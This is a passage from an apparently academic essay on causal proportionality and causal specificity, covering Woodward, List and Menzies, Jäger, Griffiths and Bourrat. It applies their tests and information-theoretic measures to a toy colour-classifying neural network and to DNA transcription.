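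A hidden unit in a trained network often feeds into many later calculations, so Hitchcock's point applies to it. Suppose we gave the colour network a second output that named the shade. RED would still be enough to explain "peck", but not why the second output was "scarlet" rather than "crimson", so a single model of both outputs would need EXACT.

### Conditional irrelevance

(P*) permits us to use a coarse variable when it loses nothing that matters to the effect. Woodward calls the relation that makes this possible conditional irrelevance, and he defines it through interventions. A variable is unconditionally relevant to an effect E if some intervention on it would change E, and unconditionally irrelevant if none would. A fine variable Y is then irrelevant to E conditional on a coarse variable X if

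1. X is unconditionally relevant to E;
2. Y is unconditionally relevant to E; and
3. once X is fixed at some value, no intervention on Y that is consistent with that value changes E.

Clause 2 requires that detail matter before we can call it irrelevant, because Woodward wants to pick out detail whose relevance the coarse variable already captures. The serial number on a gas cylinder never made any difference to the pressure inside, so it had no relevance for a coarser variable to capture.

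His main example is the gas itself. Each molecule's position takes three numbers to describe and its momentum three more, so a complete description of N molecules contains 6N numbers. Those numbers matter, because if all the molecules moved faster the pressure would rise. But a few variables are almost always enough to determine the pressure, because once the temperature and volume are fixed, rearranging the molecules in any way that respects those two values hardly ever changes it.

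"Hardly ever" is needed because clause 3 is not strictly true of gases. Some rare arrangements behave differently, though they form a set of measure zero, which roughly means that a state picked at random has no chance of being one of them. Woodward therefore allows weaker versions of clause 3, in which the fine detail need only be irrelevant for almost all of its values, or for all values within some large range that includes the likely ones.

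Woodward gives another case from chemistry in *Downward Causation and Levels*. If the forces inside atomic nuclei were different enough, there would be no stable atoms, so those forces are relevant to how atoms combine. But what matters about them is captured by a few variables, such as the mass and charge of the nucleus. Once a chemist knows those, more information about the inside of the nucleus will not help her explain how atoms combine.

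Conditional irrelevance is always relative to a particular effect. Once the thermodynamic variables of a gas are fixed, molecular detail makes no further difference to many aspects of its behaviour, but physicists need quantum mechanics to explain its specific heat, the amount of heat needed to warm it by a degree. Woodward also doubts that fixing psychological variables makes all further detail about the brain irrelevant. If some facts about neurons still make a difference to what a person does once her beliefs and desires are fixed, an explanation that mixes psychology and neurobiology will be better than a purely psychological one. He thinks this is the right result and that a theory of explanation shouldn't try to avoid it.

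### Explanations that somebody can produce

(P*) compares only explanations that somebody can actually exhibit. This is part of Woodward's answer to the objection that (P*) will always favor the most fundamental description. Even if stock market movements follow in principle from the laws of particle physics, pointing this out does not explain why prices fell on Tuesday, because it does not tell us what the prices depended on.

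Woodward's best illustration is Richard Feynman, who said in the mid-1950s that he did not understand why superconductivity occurs. Feynman had helped create the theory that governs the electrons in a superconductor, so he presumably believed that the theory contained an explanation. He lacked the derivation, and John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer later won a Nobel Prize for supplying an explanation. The difference between his position and theirs is like the difference between knowing that a theorem has a proof and having the proof. Woodward regards this difference as objective, even though human limitations affect which explanations people manage to produce.

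Coarse explanations succeed because of facts about the system being explained, not because of those limitations. Nigel Goldenfeld and Leo Kadanoff, two physicists whom Woodward quotes, observe that an engineer can model a bulldozer without modelling its quarks. Her model works because tiny differences among the quarks are conditionally irrelevant to how the bulldozer moves. If they did affect its motion, a situation Goldenfeld and Kadanoff call "model chaos", she would be just as keen to ignore them, but her model would fail.

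Woodward claims only that when conditional irrelevance holds, a coarse explanation is no worse than a complete microscopic one. He does not claim that the coarse one would be better if we had both.

The distinction between exhibiting an explanation and knowing that one exists is hard to apply to neural networks. A researcher can have every weight of her network and compute the output after any patch. Woodward says that a derivation can count as exhibited even if it is too long for people to follow, so a single run of the network arguably answers a single question about what would have happened. But the weights only imply the whole pattern of dependence; they don't display it. To exhibit how an output depends on a layer of several thousand activations, she needs a description from which she can read off the results of patches she has not tried. In the colour network, a table of eight rows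 is enough, which is why EXACT does as well as RED there. In a large network, a description in terms of exact activations will often fail to exhibit the pattern, as a description in terms of quarks would.

### Holding the coarse variable fixed

We can check conditional irrelevance in the colour network by going through pairs of values for h. Holding RED fixed leaves 12 pairs, six above 0 and six below, and the change of shade doesn't alter the output in any of them. RED and EXACT are also both relevant when nothing is held fixed, so EXACT is irrelevant conditional on RED.

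SCARLET does much worse. If we fix it at "not scarlet", h can still have any of seven values, which make 21 pairs. The outputs differ in 12 of these pairs, such as crimson and blue, so the shade still matters after we fix SCARLET.

Woodward notes that a coarse description is not justified merely because many different fine states can realize it, although philosophers often defend coarse descriptions this way. The different realizations must also all have the same effect. SCARLET shows why the number of realizations is not enough, since seven values of h realize "not scarlet" and only four realize "above 0".

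SCARLET/CYAN passes the test trivially, because fixing its value also fixes h, which leaves no further detail that could make a difference. Conditional irrelevance detects variables that group together cases with different effects, but not variables that leave cases out, so we still need (P*)'s comparison with RED to detect those.

### A resampling experiment

In a trained network nobody can go through every pair of activations, but a researcher can sample them. Suppose she suspects that an image classifier's output depends on one layer only through whether the layer represents the image as red. She could test this as follows:

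1. Choose the output to be explained, and write down a rule that sorts the layer's activation vectors into "red" and "not red".
2. Run the network on many images, store the vectors and sort them by the rule.
3. Take one run and overwrite its vector with one drawn at random from the other group. The output should change.
4. Go back to the original run and overwrite its vector with one drawn at random from the same group. The output should stay as it was.
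5. Repeat this for many runs from both groups, and count how often each prediction fails.

Step 4 tests for conditional irrelevance, but passing it is weak evidence without step 3. If the layer did nothing, every patch in step 4 would leave the output unchanged and the hypothesis would still pass. Step 3 establishes that both the coarse variable and the exact activations are relevant, since a patch that moves the layer from one group to the other changes both.

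A vector patched in from a different red image may also carry information about that image's shape and size. If the output depends on these, some patches in step 4 will change it for reasons unrelated to shade. To avoid this, the researcher can draw replacements from images that match the original in other respects, or choose an output that concerns colour alone. Even then, she will have tested only activations that her images produced, so a perfect score would support only the weaker kind of irrelevance, which holds for almost all values in the usual range.

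Real networks rarely give perfect scores. If 3 in every 100 patches from the same group change the output, the conclusion depends on which patches they are.

The failures may show that the researcher put the variable's boundary in the wrong place. Suppose we altered the colour network so that it pecked only when h was above 1.5. It would no longer peck at vermilion, which has h = 1. Of the 12 pairs with the same value of RED, the three that pair vermilion with another red would now differ in output. This would be a reason to give up RED, but not coarse variables in general, because "h above 1.5" would again capture all the detail that matters.

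Or the failures may all involve some further feature, such as very dark images. Then the coarse variable has captured part of the dependence, and we should add what it missed, even if that is a fact about particular activations. The result would be a mixed-level explanation like the one Woodward expects for human behaviour. In the worst case, every new variable leaves as many failures as before. The network would then be like Goldenfeld and Kadanoff's model chaos, at least for that output, and no coarse description would explain the output.

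A small number of failures with no pattern is the hardest case to judge. Woodward is willing to ignore exceptions that are rare enough, but 3% is much more than measure zero. Kinney and Lombrozo challenge Woodward on this kind of information loss with an example in which one brand of cigarettes is slightly more likely than the others to cause lung cancer. Someone who wants to avoid cancer may sensibly consider only whether to smoke, although proportionality would require her to keep track of the brand. They conclude that a theory of how to choose variables should let people discard some information that makes a difference, depending on what they want the explanation for.

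Woodward finds this mostly plausible. He says he had in mind cases like the gas, where we know from physics that almost nothing is lost, and he doubts there is one correct way to weigh proportionality against simplicity or the resources required. If he is right, a researcher can use the resampling experiment to measure how often her coarse variable fails, but she can't use (P*) to decide how many failures are too many.

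## List and Menzies: difference-making and realization-insensitivity

Woodward's (P*) ranks claims that have already passed a weak test for causation. List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle* (2009), build proportionality into the test itself, so that a candidate with too much or too little detail is not a cause. On their definition, the presence of F makes a difference to the presence of G if and only if

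1. if F were present, G would be present; and
2. if F were absent, G would be absent.

*My brain made me do it* (List and Menzies 2017) calls these the positive and the negative conditional. The positive conditional rules out causes that are not specific enough, and the negative rules out those that are too specific.

Suppose a drug comes in doses of 0, 50, 100, 150 and 200 mg and cures an illness at 150 mg or more. A patient takes 150 mg and recovers. "At least 150 mg" satisfies both conditionals. "More than 50 mg" fails the positive one, because similar patients who take 100 mg stay ill, and "exactly 150 mg" fails the negative one, because similar patients who take 200 mg also recover. (List and Menzies apply the definition only to simple deterministic systems, without backup causes that would step in if the first cause failed.)

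### Which situations are closest

To evaluate such a conditional, List and Menzies adapt a method from the philosopher David Lewis. We picture the possible situations arranged in nested spheres around the actual one, with the most similar ones in the smallest sphere. We then find the smallest sphere that contains a situation where P is true. "If P were true, Q would be true" holds if Q is true in every P-situation in that sphere. These are the closest P-situations, and several may tie.

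Lewis put only the actual situation in the innermost sphere, a requirement known as strong centring. List and Menzies require only weak centring, which allows the innermost sphere to contain other situations as well. They need the change because strong centring makes the positive conditional trivial. The patient took more than 50 mg and recovered, so "if he had taken more than 50 mg, he would have recovered" would automatically be true. Yablo faced the same problem with Socrates' sneeze and avoided it by first imagining the cause absent. List and Menzies instead widen the innermost sphere to include some patients who took 100 mg.

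List and Menzies also give two reasons for rejecting strong centring that don't depend on their theory of causation. First, Lewis himself warned that some differences between situations don't matter when we evaluate these conditionals, so a situation that differs from the actual one only in those ways should be just as close. Second, if my tea would taste sweet if I stirred in sugar, it doesn't follow that it would taste sweet if I stirred in sugar and castor oil. Under strong centring, this inference can never lead from a true premise to a false conclusion when I have in fact added both, but List and Menzies think it is equally bad whether I have added them or not.

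### Waving for a taxi

Jäger (2021), in *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, retells an example that he credits to their 2010 chapter. You wave for a taxi. Two candidate causes of your waving are your intention to wave and the exact neural state n that realizes this intention.

The intention satisfies both conditionals. In the closest situations where you intend to wave for a taxi, you wave, and if you had not intended to wave, you would not have waved. State n satisfies the positive conditional but not the negative one. If you had not been in exactly state n, you would have been in a slightly different state that also realized the intention, and you would still have waved.

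Jäger adds a third candidate, your having some intention to wave. Its positive conditional, that if you had such an intention you would wave for a taxi, may fail, because in one of the closest situations you might be waving at a friend. If it does fail, the intention to wave for a taxi is the only one of the three that caused you to wave for a taxi.

State n was still sufficient for the wave, and under Kim's exclusion principle that is enough to rule out the intention as a cause. List and Menzies reply that being sufficient for an effect is different from causing it. A man's taking a contraceptive pill is sufficient for his not becoming pregnant, but he would not have become pregnant without it either. Kim could answer that by "cause" he means something that produces its effect. List and Menzies object that neither he nor Elizabeth Anscombe, whose notion of causation he adopts, explains what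 production is.

They also discuss an experiment on real neurons that Woodward had already used. Richard Andersen and colleagues at Caltech recorded from a region of monkeys' brains that encodes plans to reach for things. From these recordings, a program predicted which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, and it was right 67.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The recordings were average firing rates, and very different sequences of firing can have the same average. If the exact sequence had been different, the monkey would probably have had the same intention and reached for the same target. List and Menzies conclude that the intention caused the reach and the exact sequence did not.

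### When one level excludes the other

The taxi example leaves open whether a higher-level cause and its realizer could ever both be difference-makers. Let M be the higher-level property, N its actual realizer and B the effect. Consider the closest situations without N, and pick out those in which M is still present because something else realizes it. The causal relation between M and B is

- *realization-insensitive* if B is present in some of these situations; and
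- *realization-sensitive* if B is absent in all of them.

List and Menzies then prove three results:

- **Downward exclusion.** M causes B and N does not if and only if M is a difference-maker for B and the relation between them is realization-insensitive.
- **Upward exclusion.** N causes B and M does not if and only if N is a difference-maker for B and either (a) B is absent in some of the closest M-situations that lack N, or (b) B is present in some of the closest situations without M, and these lie outside the smallest sphere that contains a situation without N.
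- **Compatibility.** M and N both cause B if and only if B is present in all the closest M-situations, absent in all the closest situations without M, and absent in all the closest situations without N that still have M.

The first result is the important one for higher-level causes. Suppose M is a difference-maker for B. N guarantees M, and both are actually present, so the closest N-situations are among the closest M-situations. B is present in all of those, so N's positive conditional is true. N can therefore fail only on its negative conditional, which requires B to be absent from all the closest situations without N. Any of these that also lack M are among the closest situations without M, where B is absent. So N is a cause if and only if B is also absent from all the closest situations without N where M is present.

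Whether higher and lower levels exclude each other therefore depends on the system, and analysing the concept of a cause can't establish that they do. List and Menzies nevertheless expect downward exclusion to be the usual case, because people are reluctant to accept causal claims that small changes would overturn. They borrow an example from Lewis, who imagines writing a letter that gets X a job. Y, who would otherwise have had the job, moves to another city, marries someone she meets there and has descendants, one of whom eventually dies. Without the letter, that descendant would never have lived, and so would never have died. Yet we hesitate to say that the letter caused the death, because the descendant would also never have existed if Y had left a party a little earlier. List and Menzies suggest that special sciences such as psychology similarly expect their causal claims to survive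 changes in physical realization. This is evidence about which claims scientists are willing to make, and a particular system may still be sensitive to how it is physically realized.

Bermúdez and Cahen (2015), in *Mental Causation and Exclusion*, object that downward exclusion proves too much. If the hand would have moved without its actual neural cause, because another neural state would have realized the same intention, then the actual state seems to have contributed nothing, and the movement would be a physical event without a physical cause. Menzies accepted that physical effects need not have physical difference-makers. The 2017 paper requires only that they have sufficient physical conditions, which the neural state still provides. Bermúdez and Cahen reject this response too.

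The objection is less troubling for a neural network. Excluding "h is 4" still leaves "h is above 0" as a cause, and that is also a fact about the hidden unit. An average firing rate might play the same role in the monkey's brain, though some mental states may have no such physical counterpart.

### The colour network at h = 4

To apply the test to the colour network, we need a measure of closeness. List and Menzies do not prescribe one, so we use the difference in h. When the input is scarlet, crimson is at distance 1, yellow at distance 5 and cyan at distance 8. If the innermost sphere has radius r, it contains every situation whose h is within r of scarlet's value, 4.

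RED passes for every value of r, because every red input produces "peck" and the closest input that is not red is yellow, which produces "no peck". SCARLET always fails, because the closest alternative to h = 4 is crimson's h = 3, which still produces "peck". This is downward exclusion, and patching in h = 3 is enough to demonstrate it.

COLOURED satisfies the negative conditional, since a blank card produces "no peck". It satisfies the positive conditional if r is under 5, because every coloured input in the innermost sphere is then red, but fails it if r is 5 or more, because the sphere then includes yellow.

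If we change the readout, the last step of the calculation, so that the output is "peck" only when h is above 3.5, scarlet is the only colour that gets a peck. SCARLET passes, because replacing 4 with 3 now changes the output. RED's negative conditional is still true, but its positive conditional is false if the innermost sphere includes crimson.

| Readout | Candidate | r under 1 | r from 1 to just under 5 | r of 5 or more |
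|---|---|---|---|---|
| h above 0 | RED | passes | passes | passes |
| h above 0 | SCARLET | fails | fails | fails |
| h above 0 | COLOURED | passes | passes | fails |
| h above 3.5 | RED | passes | fails | fails |
| h above 3.5 | SCARLET | passes | passes | passes |
| h above 3.5 | COLOURED | passes | fails | fails |

With the changed readout, RED and SCARLET are both causes when r is under 1, as the compatibility result allows. When r is 1 or more, SCARLET excludes RED by clause (a), which is upward exclusion. Clause (b) would apply if r were under 1 and the network pecked only at scarlet and yellow. SCARLET would be a cause, but RED would fail its negative conditional because the network would peck at yellow, the closest colour that is not red.

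The test depends only on whether a property is present or absent, so the first of the two other candidates, EXACT's having the value 4, is equivalent to SCARLET. The second, SCARLET/CYAN's having the value 4, is also equivalent to SCARLET unless we remove the six other colours from the possible situations.

A realization-insensitive relation can be more fragile than its name suggests, because the definition requires only that the effect survive in some of the closest alternatives. Suppose the output is "peck" when h is above 2.5, the input is crimson, and r is under 1. The closest alternatives to h = 3 are 4, which produces a peck, and 2, which doesn't. "h is exactly 3" is therefore not a difference-maker, RED is, and the relation between RED and the output counts as realization-insensitive. But patching in a 2 would stop the peck, even though h would still be above 0.

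### Jäger's two objections

Jäger's first objection is that the negative conditional does not always rule out excess detail. In one case, Sophie's experimenters put a crimson disk and a blue disk in a box and draw one at random. They draw the crimson disk and she pecks. If the disk had not been crimson, it would have been blue, and she would not have pecked. The disk's being crimson therefore satisfies both the positive and the negative conditional, so it counts as a cause. But Sophie's training has not changed, and the contents of the box should not make the shade any more relevant to her pecking. Yablo's sloppy Socrates raises the same problem.

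The definition of realization-sensitivity also gives an odd result here. None of the closest situations without a crimson disk contains a red one, so it is trivially true that Sophie doesn't peck in any of those situations where the disk is red. The relation between red and the peck therefore counts as realization-sensitive, even though she would peck at any shade of red.

List and Menzies could reply that closeness varies with context, and that another red disk is a closer alternative whether or not the box contains one. We made a similar choice when we measured closeness by h, which is why SCARLET fails even if the network receives only scarlet and cyan inputs. But the conditionals then no longer describe what would have happened in the experiment as it was set up.

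The second objection concerns the size of the innermost sphere, on which many of the verdicts in the table depend. Jäger illustrates this with the taxi example. If the sphere is small, both your intention to wave for a taxi and your having some intention to wave are causes. If it is somewhat larger, it includes the situation where you wave at a friend, and only the more specific intention is a cause. If it is larger still, it includes situations where you intend to wave for a taxi but a sudden weakness prevents you, and neither intention is a cause.

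Jäger argues that List and Menzies' theory doesn't determine which size is right. He doesn't think we can work it out from how people use such conditionals either. Suppose Anna bets Beth a dollar that if she flicked the switch, the light would come on. She flicks it and the light comes on. Beth can't refuse to pay on the grounds that the cable is brittle and the light might easily have stayed off. People evidently treat the conditional as true once both its parts are true, as strong centring implies. Jäger also points out that Lewis's remark about differences that don't count is compatible with strong centring, because there may be no situations that differ from the actual one *only* in those ways.

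List and Menzies say that context and the rules of particular disciplines determine which background conditions may vary. Economists, for instance, sometimes require a causal relation to hold regardless of what the people involved know. This helps us decide what kinds of situation belong in the innermost sphere, but not how far it should extend. Jäger proves that whenever a property and its realizer both pass, we can resize the sphere so that only one passes. With the readout at 3.5, for example, increasing r from 0.5 to 1 makes RED fail. So the cases List and Menzies use to show that exclusion can fail, in which both levels are causes, may result only from the choice of sphere.

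### The repair

Jäger replaces both conditionals with a version of Yablo's two conditions: a cause must be required for its effect and enough for it. When testing whether a cause is required, he excludes artificially disjunctive events, such as the target's either being red or having a worm on it.

He does not need to add the negative conditional, because it follows from the cause being required. The least specific event is one that occurs in every possible situation, such as the world's existing. If a cause is required, the effect would not have occurred had the world existed without that cause, which is the negative conditional.

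The repair solves the problem of the two disks. To test whether crimson was required, we imagine a disk that is red but not crimson, even though the box contains no such disk. Sophie would have pecked at it, so crimson was not required. The repair also works with strong centring, so we don't have to choose a sphere size. In the original colour network, only RED passes, as it did under Yablo's principle. When the readout is 3.5, SCARLET passes and RED fails because it is not enough.

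Jäger's version also restores the exclusion principle for proportional causes. Suppose x and a more specific event z both caused y. Since x is enough for y, the more specific z is not required, so z did not cause y after all. A higher-level event can still cause an effect, but its realizer cannot also cause that effect.

One drawback is that proportional causes become very detailed in another way. Sophie would not have pecked at a red disk if she had been unable to move, so the disk's being red was not strictly enough to make her peck. The cause must also include her ability to move, the disk's being within reach, and so on. Jäger accepts this and treats the disk's being red as one contribution to a larger whole cause. In the colour network, the whole cause would include the connection through which h affects the output. The verdicts above treat that connection as a fixed background condition.

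### A local test

Marras and Yli-Vakkuri, in *Causal and Explanatory Autonomy*, explain how List and Menzies' test differs from Woodward's minimal one. For Woodward, X causes Y if *some* intervention on X would change Y. List and Menzies in effect require that *all* the closest interventions on X would change Y. Red and crimson therefore both pass Woodward's test, but only red passes List and Menzies'.

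List and Menzies's test is also more lenient than the stricter test Woodward considered, because it excludes more distant interventions. COLOURED fails the stricter test but passes theirs if the innermost sphere is small enough.

The verdicts also depend on which run we are explaining. With the original readout and r = 3, COLOURED passes when the input is scarlet, since yellow is at distance 5, but fails when the input is vermilion, since yellow is then only at distance 2. Verdicts under Woodward's (P*) don't vary in this way, because they depend on how much of the whole pattern of dependence a variable exhibits.

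The two approaches can favour different variables. Suppose the network pecked at cyan as well as the four reds. For the run on scarlet, RED would still be a difference-maker as long as r was under 8, because the network would still not peck at the closest colours that are not red. Under (P*), EXACT would now be better than RED, since "not red" would group cyan with three colours that get no peck. A researcher who wants to know why the network pecked at scarlet may reasonably cite RED, but if she uses RED to predict the output for every colour, she will be wrong about cyan.

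## Causal specificity measured in bits

In transcription, the first step in making a protein, an enzyme called RNA polymerase copies a stretch of DNA into RNA. Both the polymerase and the DNA pass Woodward's minimal test as causes of the RNA, since removing the polymerase stops the cell from making any RNA, and changing the DNA sequence changes the RNA sequence. To show how their roles differ, Woodward compares the polymerase to a radio's on-off switch, which affects whether we hear anything, and the DNA to its tuning dial, which affects which station we hear.

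Proportionality doesn't capture this difference, because it compares descriptions of one cause, and a switch and a dial are two causes. The dial has more causal specificity, which means that setting it gives finer control over the effect. Biologists and philosophers care about specificity because some of them hold that there is no principled way to single out genes from the many other factors that shape a developing organism. If DNA is a more specific cause than those factors, specificity may provide a principled way to single it out.

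(Until now "specific" has meant "detailed", as when scarlet is more specific than red. Causal specificity is a relation between a cause and an effect, and a very detailed variable can have little of it.)

### Fine control and one-to-one matching

In 2010 Woodward distinguished two senses in which a cause can be specific. The first is influence, which he traces to David Lewis. A cause has influence when many different values of it lead to many different values of the effect. A radio dial with 32 stations has more influence than one with four.

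In the second sense, a cause is specific if it has only one effect and that effect has no other cause. Smoking is not a very specific cause of lung cancer in this sense, because smoking has many other effects and asbestos also causes lung cancer. Woodward mostly applies this idea to whole variables, but also to their values. Each value of the cause should then lead to a single value of the effect, and each value of the effect should come from a single value of the cause.

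A cause can be specific in one sense without being specific in the other. A light switch's positions match the bulb's states one-to-one, but there are only two of them, so the switch has little influence. A radio dial with 100 positions, two neighbouring ones for each station, has more influence because it selects among 50 stations, but its positions don't match the stations one-to-one.

Woodward does not claim that specific causes are always more important. Smoking, for example, is a nonspecific cause because it has many effects, and nearly all of them are bad, which is a strong reason to reduce it.

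### Entropy and mutual information

To measure influence, we need to measure uncertainty first. If someone picks one of the eight colours at random, you can find out which with three yes-or-no questions, because each can halve the number of colours that remain. The colour therefore has an entropy of 3 bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, because one question is enough to find out how the coin landed.

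The general formula also covers outcomes that are not equally likely. If the outcomes have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the entropy is

H = p₁ log₂(1/p₁) + … + pₙ log₂(1/pₙ).

Take the question whether the colour is scarlet. The answer is yes with probability 1/8 and no with probability 7/8, which gives 0.54 bits. This is lower than the entropy of a coin because you could usually guess the answer. (You can't ask half a question, but with a long series of cards you could combine your questions so as to need little more than half a question per card.)

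Mutual information is the amount by which learning one variable reduces the entropy of another. For a cause C and an effect E,

I(C; E) = H(E) − H(E | C),

where H(E | C) is the entropy that E still has, on average, once you know C. If C leaves E exactly as uncertain as before, the mutual information is 0. If C settles E completely, it equals the whole entropy of E.

Mutual information by itself measures correlation. Yellow fingers carry information about lung cancer because smoking causes both, but painting someone's fingers yellow doesn't cause cancer. Griffiths, Pocheville, Calcott and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, therefore calculate the mutual information between the effect and interventions on the cause. An experimenter sets C to its various values with chosen probabilities, and the measure is how much information those settings give about E. The measure is 0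 bits for finger color and lung cancer.

If a hidden unit in the colour network copied h but fed into nothing, its activation would predict the output perfectly in ordinary runs, but patching it would never change the output.

### DNA against polymerase and splicing

Griffiths and colleagues apply the measure to a simple model of transcription. The DNA has four possible sequences, each equally likely, and the polymerase is present half the time. Each DNA sequence produces its own RNA sequence if the polymerase is present, and no RNA is produced otherwise. The effect is therefore no RNA with probability 1/2, or one of four RNA sequences with probability 1/8 each, which gives it an entropy of 2 bits.

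Setting whether the polymerase is present removes 1 of those 2 bits. If it is absent, no uncertainty remains. If it is present, four equally likely sequences remain, which is 2 bits, so the average remaining uncertainty is 1 bit. Setting the DNA also removes 1 bit, because it leaves open only whether the polymerase is present. The DNA (the dial) and the polymerase (the switch) are therefore equally specific by this measure, contrary to what the radio analogy suggested.

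DNA scores higher than the polymerase only when there are more than four possible sequences. Each doubling of the number of sequences adds half a bit to DNA's score, while the polymerase stays at 1 bit, the maximum for a variable with two values. Real genes have far more than four possible sequences. If every sequence of 100 bases were equally likely, DNA would score 100 bits. But biologists disagree about which sequences to include and how to weight them, and Griffiths and colleagues show that specificity has no definite value until someone chooses the probabilities.

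Splicing competes more strongly with DNA in causal specificity than polymerase does. In many organisms, the cell cuts up the first RNA copy of a gene and joins some of the pieces, and it can make several RNAs from one gene by joining different pieces. Bourrat's *Variation of information as a measure of one-to-one causal specificity* describes a case with two DNA sequences and four splicing mechanisms, in which each sequence can yield four RNAs. If all eight combinations are equally likely and give different RNAs, DNA carries 1 bit of information about the RNA and splicing carries 2.

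When Griffiths and colleagues considered the differences that actually arise as an organism develops, they found that DNA was not significantly more specific than splicing. This makes sense because nearly all the cells in a body have the same DNA but splice its RNA transcripts differently. Stotz and Griffiths (2017), in *Biological Information, causality and specificity*, conclude more broadly that specificity, which they identify with biological information, is spread over many kinds of molecule and process. The measure therefore separates dials from switches, but genes are not the only causes that qualify as dials.

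### Variation of information

Mutual information measures influence, but it can be just as high when the values of cause and effect don't match one to one. Bourrat illustrates this with two strains of bacteria. In the first, a gene has four variants, two of which make the bacteria resistant to an antibiotic. In the second, the gene has two variants, one of which makes them resistant. If the variants are equally likely, the gene carries 1 bit of information about resistance in both strains. But replacing the gene with a different variant at random changes the resistance two times out of three in the first strain and every time in the second.

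To measure the second sense of specificity, Bourrat uses a quantity called variation of information:

VI(C; E) = H(E | C) + H(C | E).

As before, an intervention sets C. The first term is above 0 if some value of the cause can lead to more than one value of the effect. The second is above 0 if some value of the effect can come from more than one value of the cause. A one-to-one match between cause and effect scores 0, so higher numbers mean *less* specificity. The first strain scores 1 bit, because knowing that the bacteria are resistant leaves two variants possible. The second strain scores 0.

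Variables with more entropy tend to get higher scores, so to compare two nonzero scores, Bourrat divides each by the joint entropy of its cause and effect. The normalised score runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no connection.

The table shows both measures for the transcription model. The figures for 8, 16 and 32 sequences also apply to a radio with the same number of stations that is on half the time.

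| DNA sequences | Bits carried by DNA | Bits carried by polymerase | Normalised variation, DNA | Normalised variation, polymerase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 16 | 2 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 32 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

With eight sequences, DNA has more influence than polymerase, but its match with the RNA is slightly further from one-to-one than polymerase's. DNA does better on both measures only with ten or more sequences. In this model, DNA's normalised distance from a one-to-one match never falls below 0.5, because the polymerase is absent half the time and every sequence then gives the same result.

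### Instructive and permissive causes

Embryologists make a distinction similar to the one between dials and switches. In 1924 Hans Spemann and Hilde Mangold transplanted a cluster of cells into a developing salamander and produced an embryo with two heads. At first the transplanted cells seemed to supply the instructions for building a head. Later experiments showed that the neighbouring cells could already build one and that the transplant had only triggered them to do so. Biologists call a cause instructive if it supplies instructions and permissive if it only triggers an existing ability. Scott Gilbert explains the terms with his own textbook. Reviewers who persuade him to rewrite a chapter have an instructive influence on the book, while the printer has a permissive one.

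Woodward suggested that permissive causes are generally less specific than instructive ones. Calcott (2017), in *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction*, argues that comparing the specificity of two causes is not enough to draw the distinction. To show this, he invents a board studded with pins. A ball dropped through one of two slots at the top bounces off the pins and lands in one of four buckets. The choice of slot represents a trigger like Spemann and Mangold's transplant, and the arrangement of the pins represents the abilities the cells already have.

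Two of Calcott's pin arrangements differ in a way that mutual information does not measure. In one, a ball from the left slot lands in bucket 1 or 2 and a ball from the right slot lands in bucket 3 or 4, with even odds each time. In the other, the left slot always leads to bucket 2 and the right slot always leads to bucket 3. The slot carries 1 bit of information about the bucket in both arrangements, but it determines the bucket only in the second. Calcott calls this precision, and he counts the slot as a permissive cause only under arrangements that make it precise. The slot has only two values and there are four buckets, so the pins must explain how the slot controls the result so exactly.

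Calcott then simulated 3,306,664 arrangements of the pins. If we compare the two causes directly, averaging over all values of the other, the slot carries about 0.67 bits of information about the bucket and the pins only about 0.26. This suggests that the slot is the more instructive cause, which seems backwards. He proposes instead measuring how the pins affect the *relation* between slots and buckets. The arrangements produce 5,683 different relations, and the choice of arrangement carries about 8.2 bits about which one holds, more than a radio dial with 256 stations could carry about which station is playing.

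We can apply the same method to the radio by measuring the dial's effect separately with the switch on and with it off. With eight stations, the dial carries 3 bits when the radio is on and none when it is off. The switch carries 1 bit about whether the radio is on or off.

Bourrat (2019), in *On Calcott's permissive and instructive cause distinction*, replies that we can compare causes directly if we use both senses of specificity. Calcott's precision requires only that the cause determine the effect, which is half of one-to-one matching. Bourrat proposes that the instructive cause has more mutual information and less normalised variation of information than the permissive cause. If the two measures disagree, as they do for a radio with eight stations, the distinction is no longer useful.

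Bourrat applies the proposal to the radio but not to Calcott's board, though Calcott's figures are enough to test it there. The pins have an entropy of almost 22 bits and carry only 0.26 bits about the bucket, so their normalised variation of information is about 0.99. The slot's is at most about 0.71. The slot therefore does better on both measures, and Bourrat's proposal makes it the instructive cause and the pins the permissive one. Even with the second measure, comparing how each cause affects the bucket gives the wrong answer, because the pins are instructive through how they shape the slot's influence.

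### The colour network in bits

Suppose the eight values of h in the colour network are equally likely. The output is "peck" half the time, so its entropy is 1 bit, and no variable can carry more than 1 bit about it. For SCARLET/CYAN, we use only its two values, each with probability 1/2.

| Variable | Entropy | Mutual information with the output | Variation of information | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
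| EXACT | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.67 |
| RED | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| SCARLET | 0.54 | 0.14 | 1.27 | 0.90 |
| SCARLET/CYAN | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

SCARLET carries little information about pecking because its value is "not scarlet" for seven of the eight colours, and three of those seven get a peck while four don't. In those seven cases we are nearly as uncertain as before. SCARLET's variation of information is lower than EXACT's, but only because SCARLET has so little entropy. After normalising, SCARLET's is higher.

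Mutual information cannot distinguish EXACT from RED. Once we know whether h is above 0, the output is certain, so learning that h is 4 adds 0 bits of information about it. The exact value is therefore conditionally irrelevant in Woodward's sense. The same would be true if we divided each colour into a thousand shades.

The tie between EXACT and RED depends on RED's boundary matching the threshold at which the network pecks. If the network pecked only when h was above 1.5, EXACT would carry 0.95 bits, the whole entropy of the new output, and RED would carry only 0.55. Mutual information is therefore lower when a variable leaves out detail that matters, but including irrelevant detail doesn't reduce it.

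Variation of information does penalise the unnecessary detail. EXACT scores 2 bits because knowing that the output was "peck" leaves four values of h possible. The two variables that score 0, RED and SCARLET/CYAN, are also the two that satisfied Woodward's 2010 definition of proportionality, because both standards require a one-to-one match. So variation of information also has the faults that led Woodward to abandon that definition, such as failing to penalise SCARLET/CYAN for ignoring six colours.

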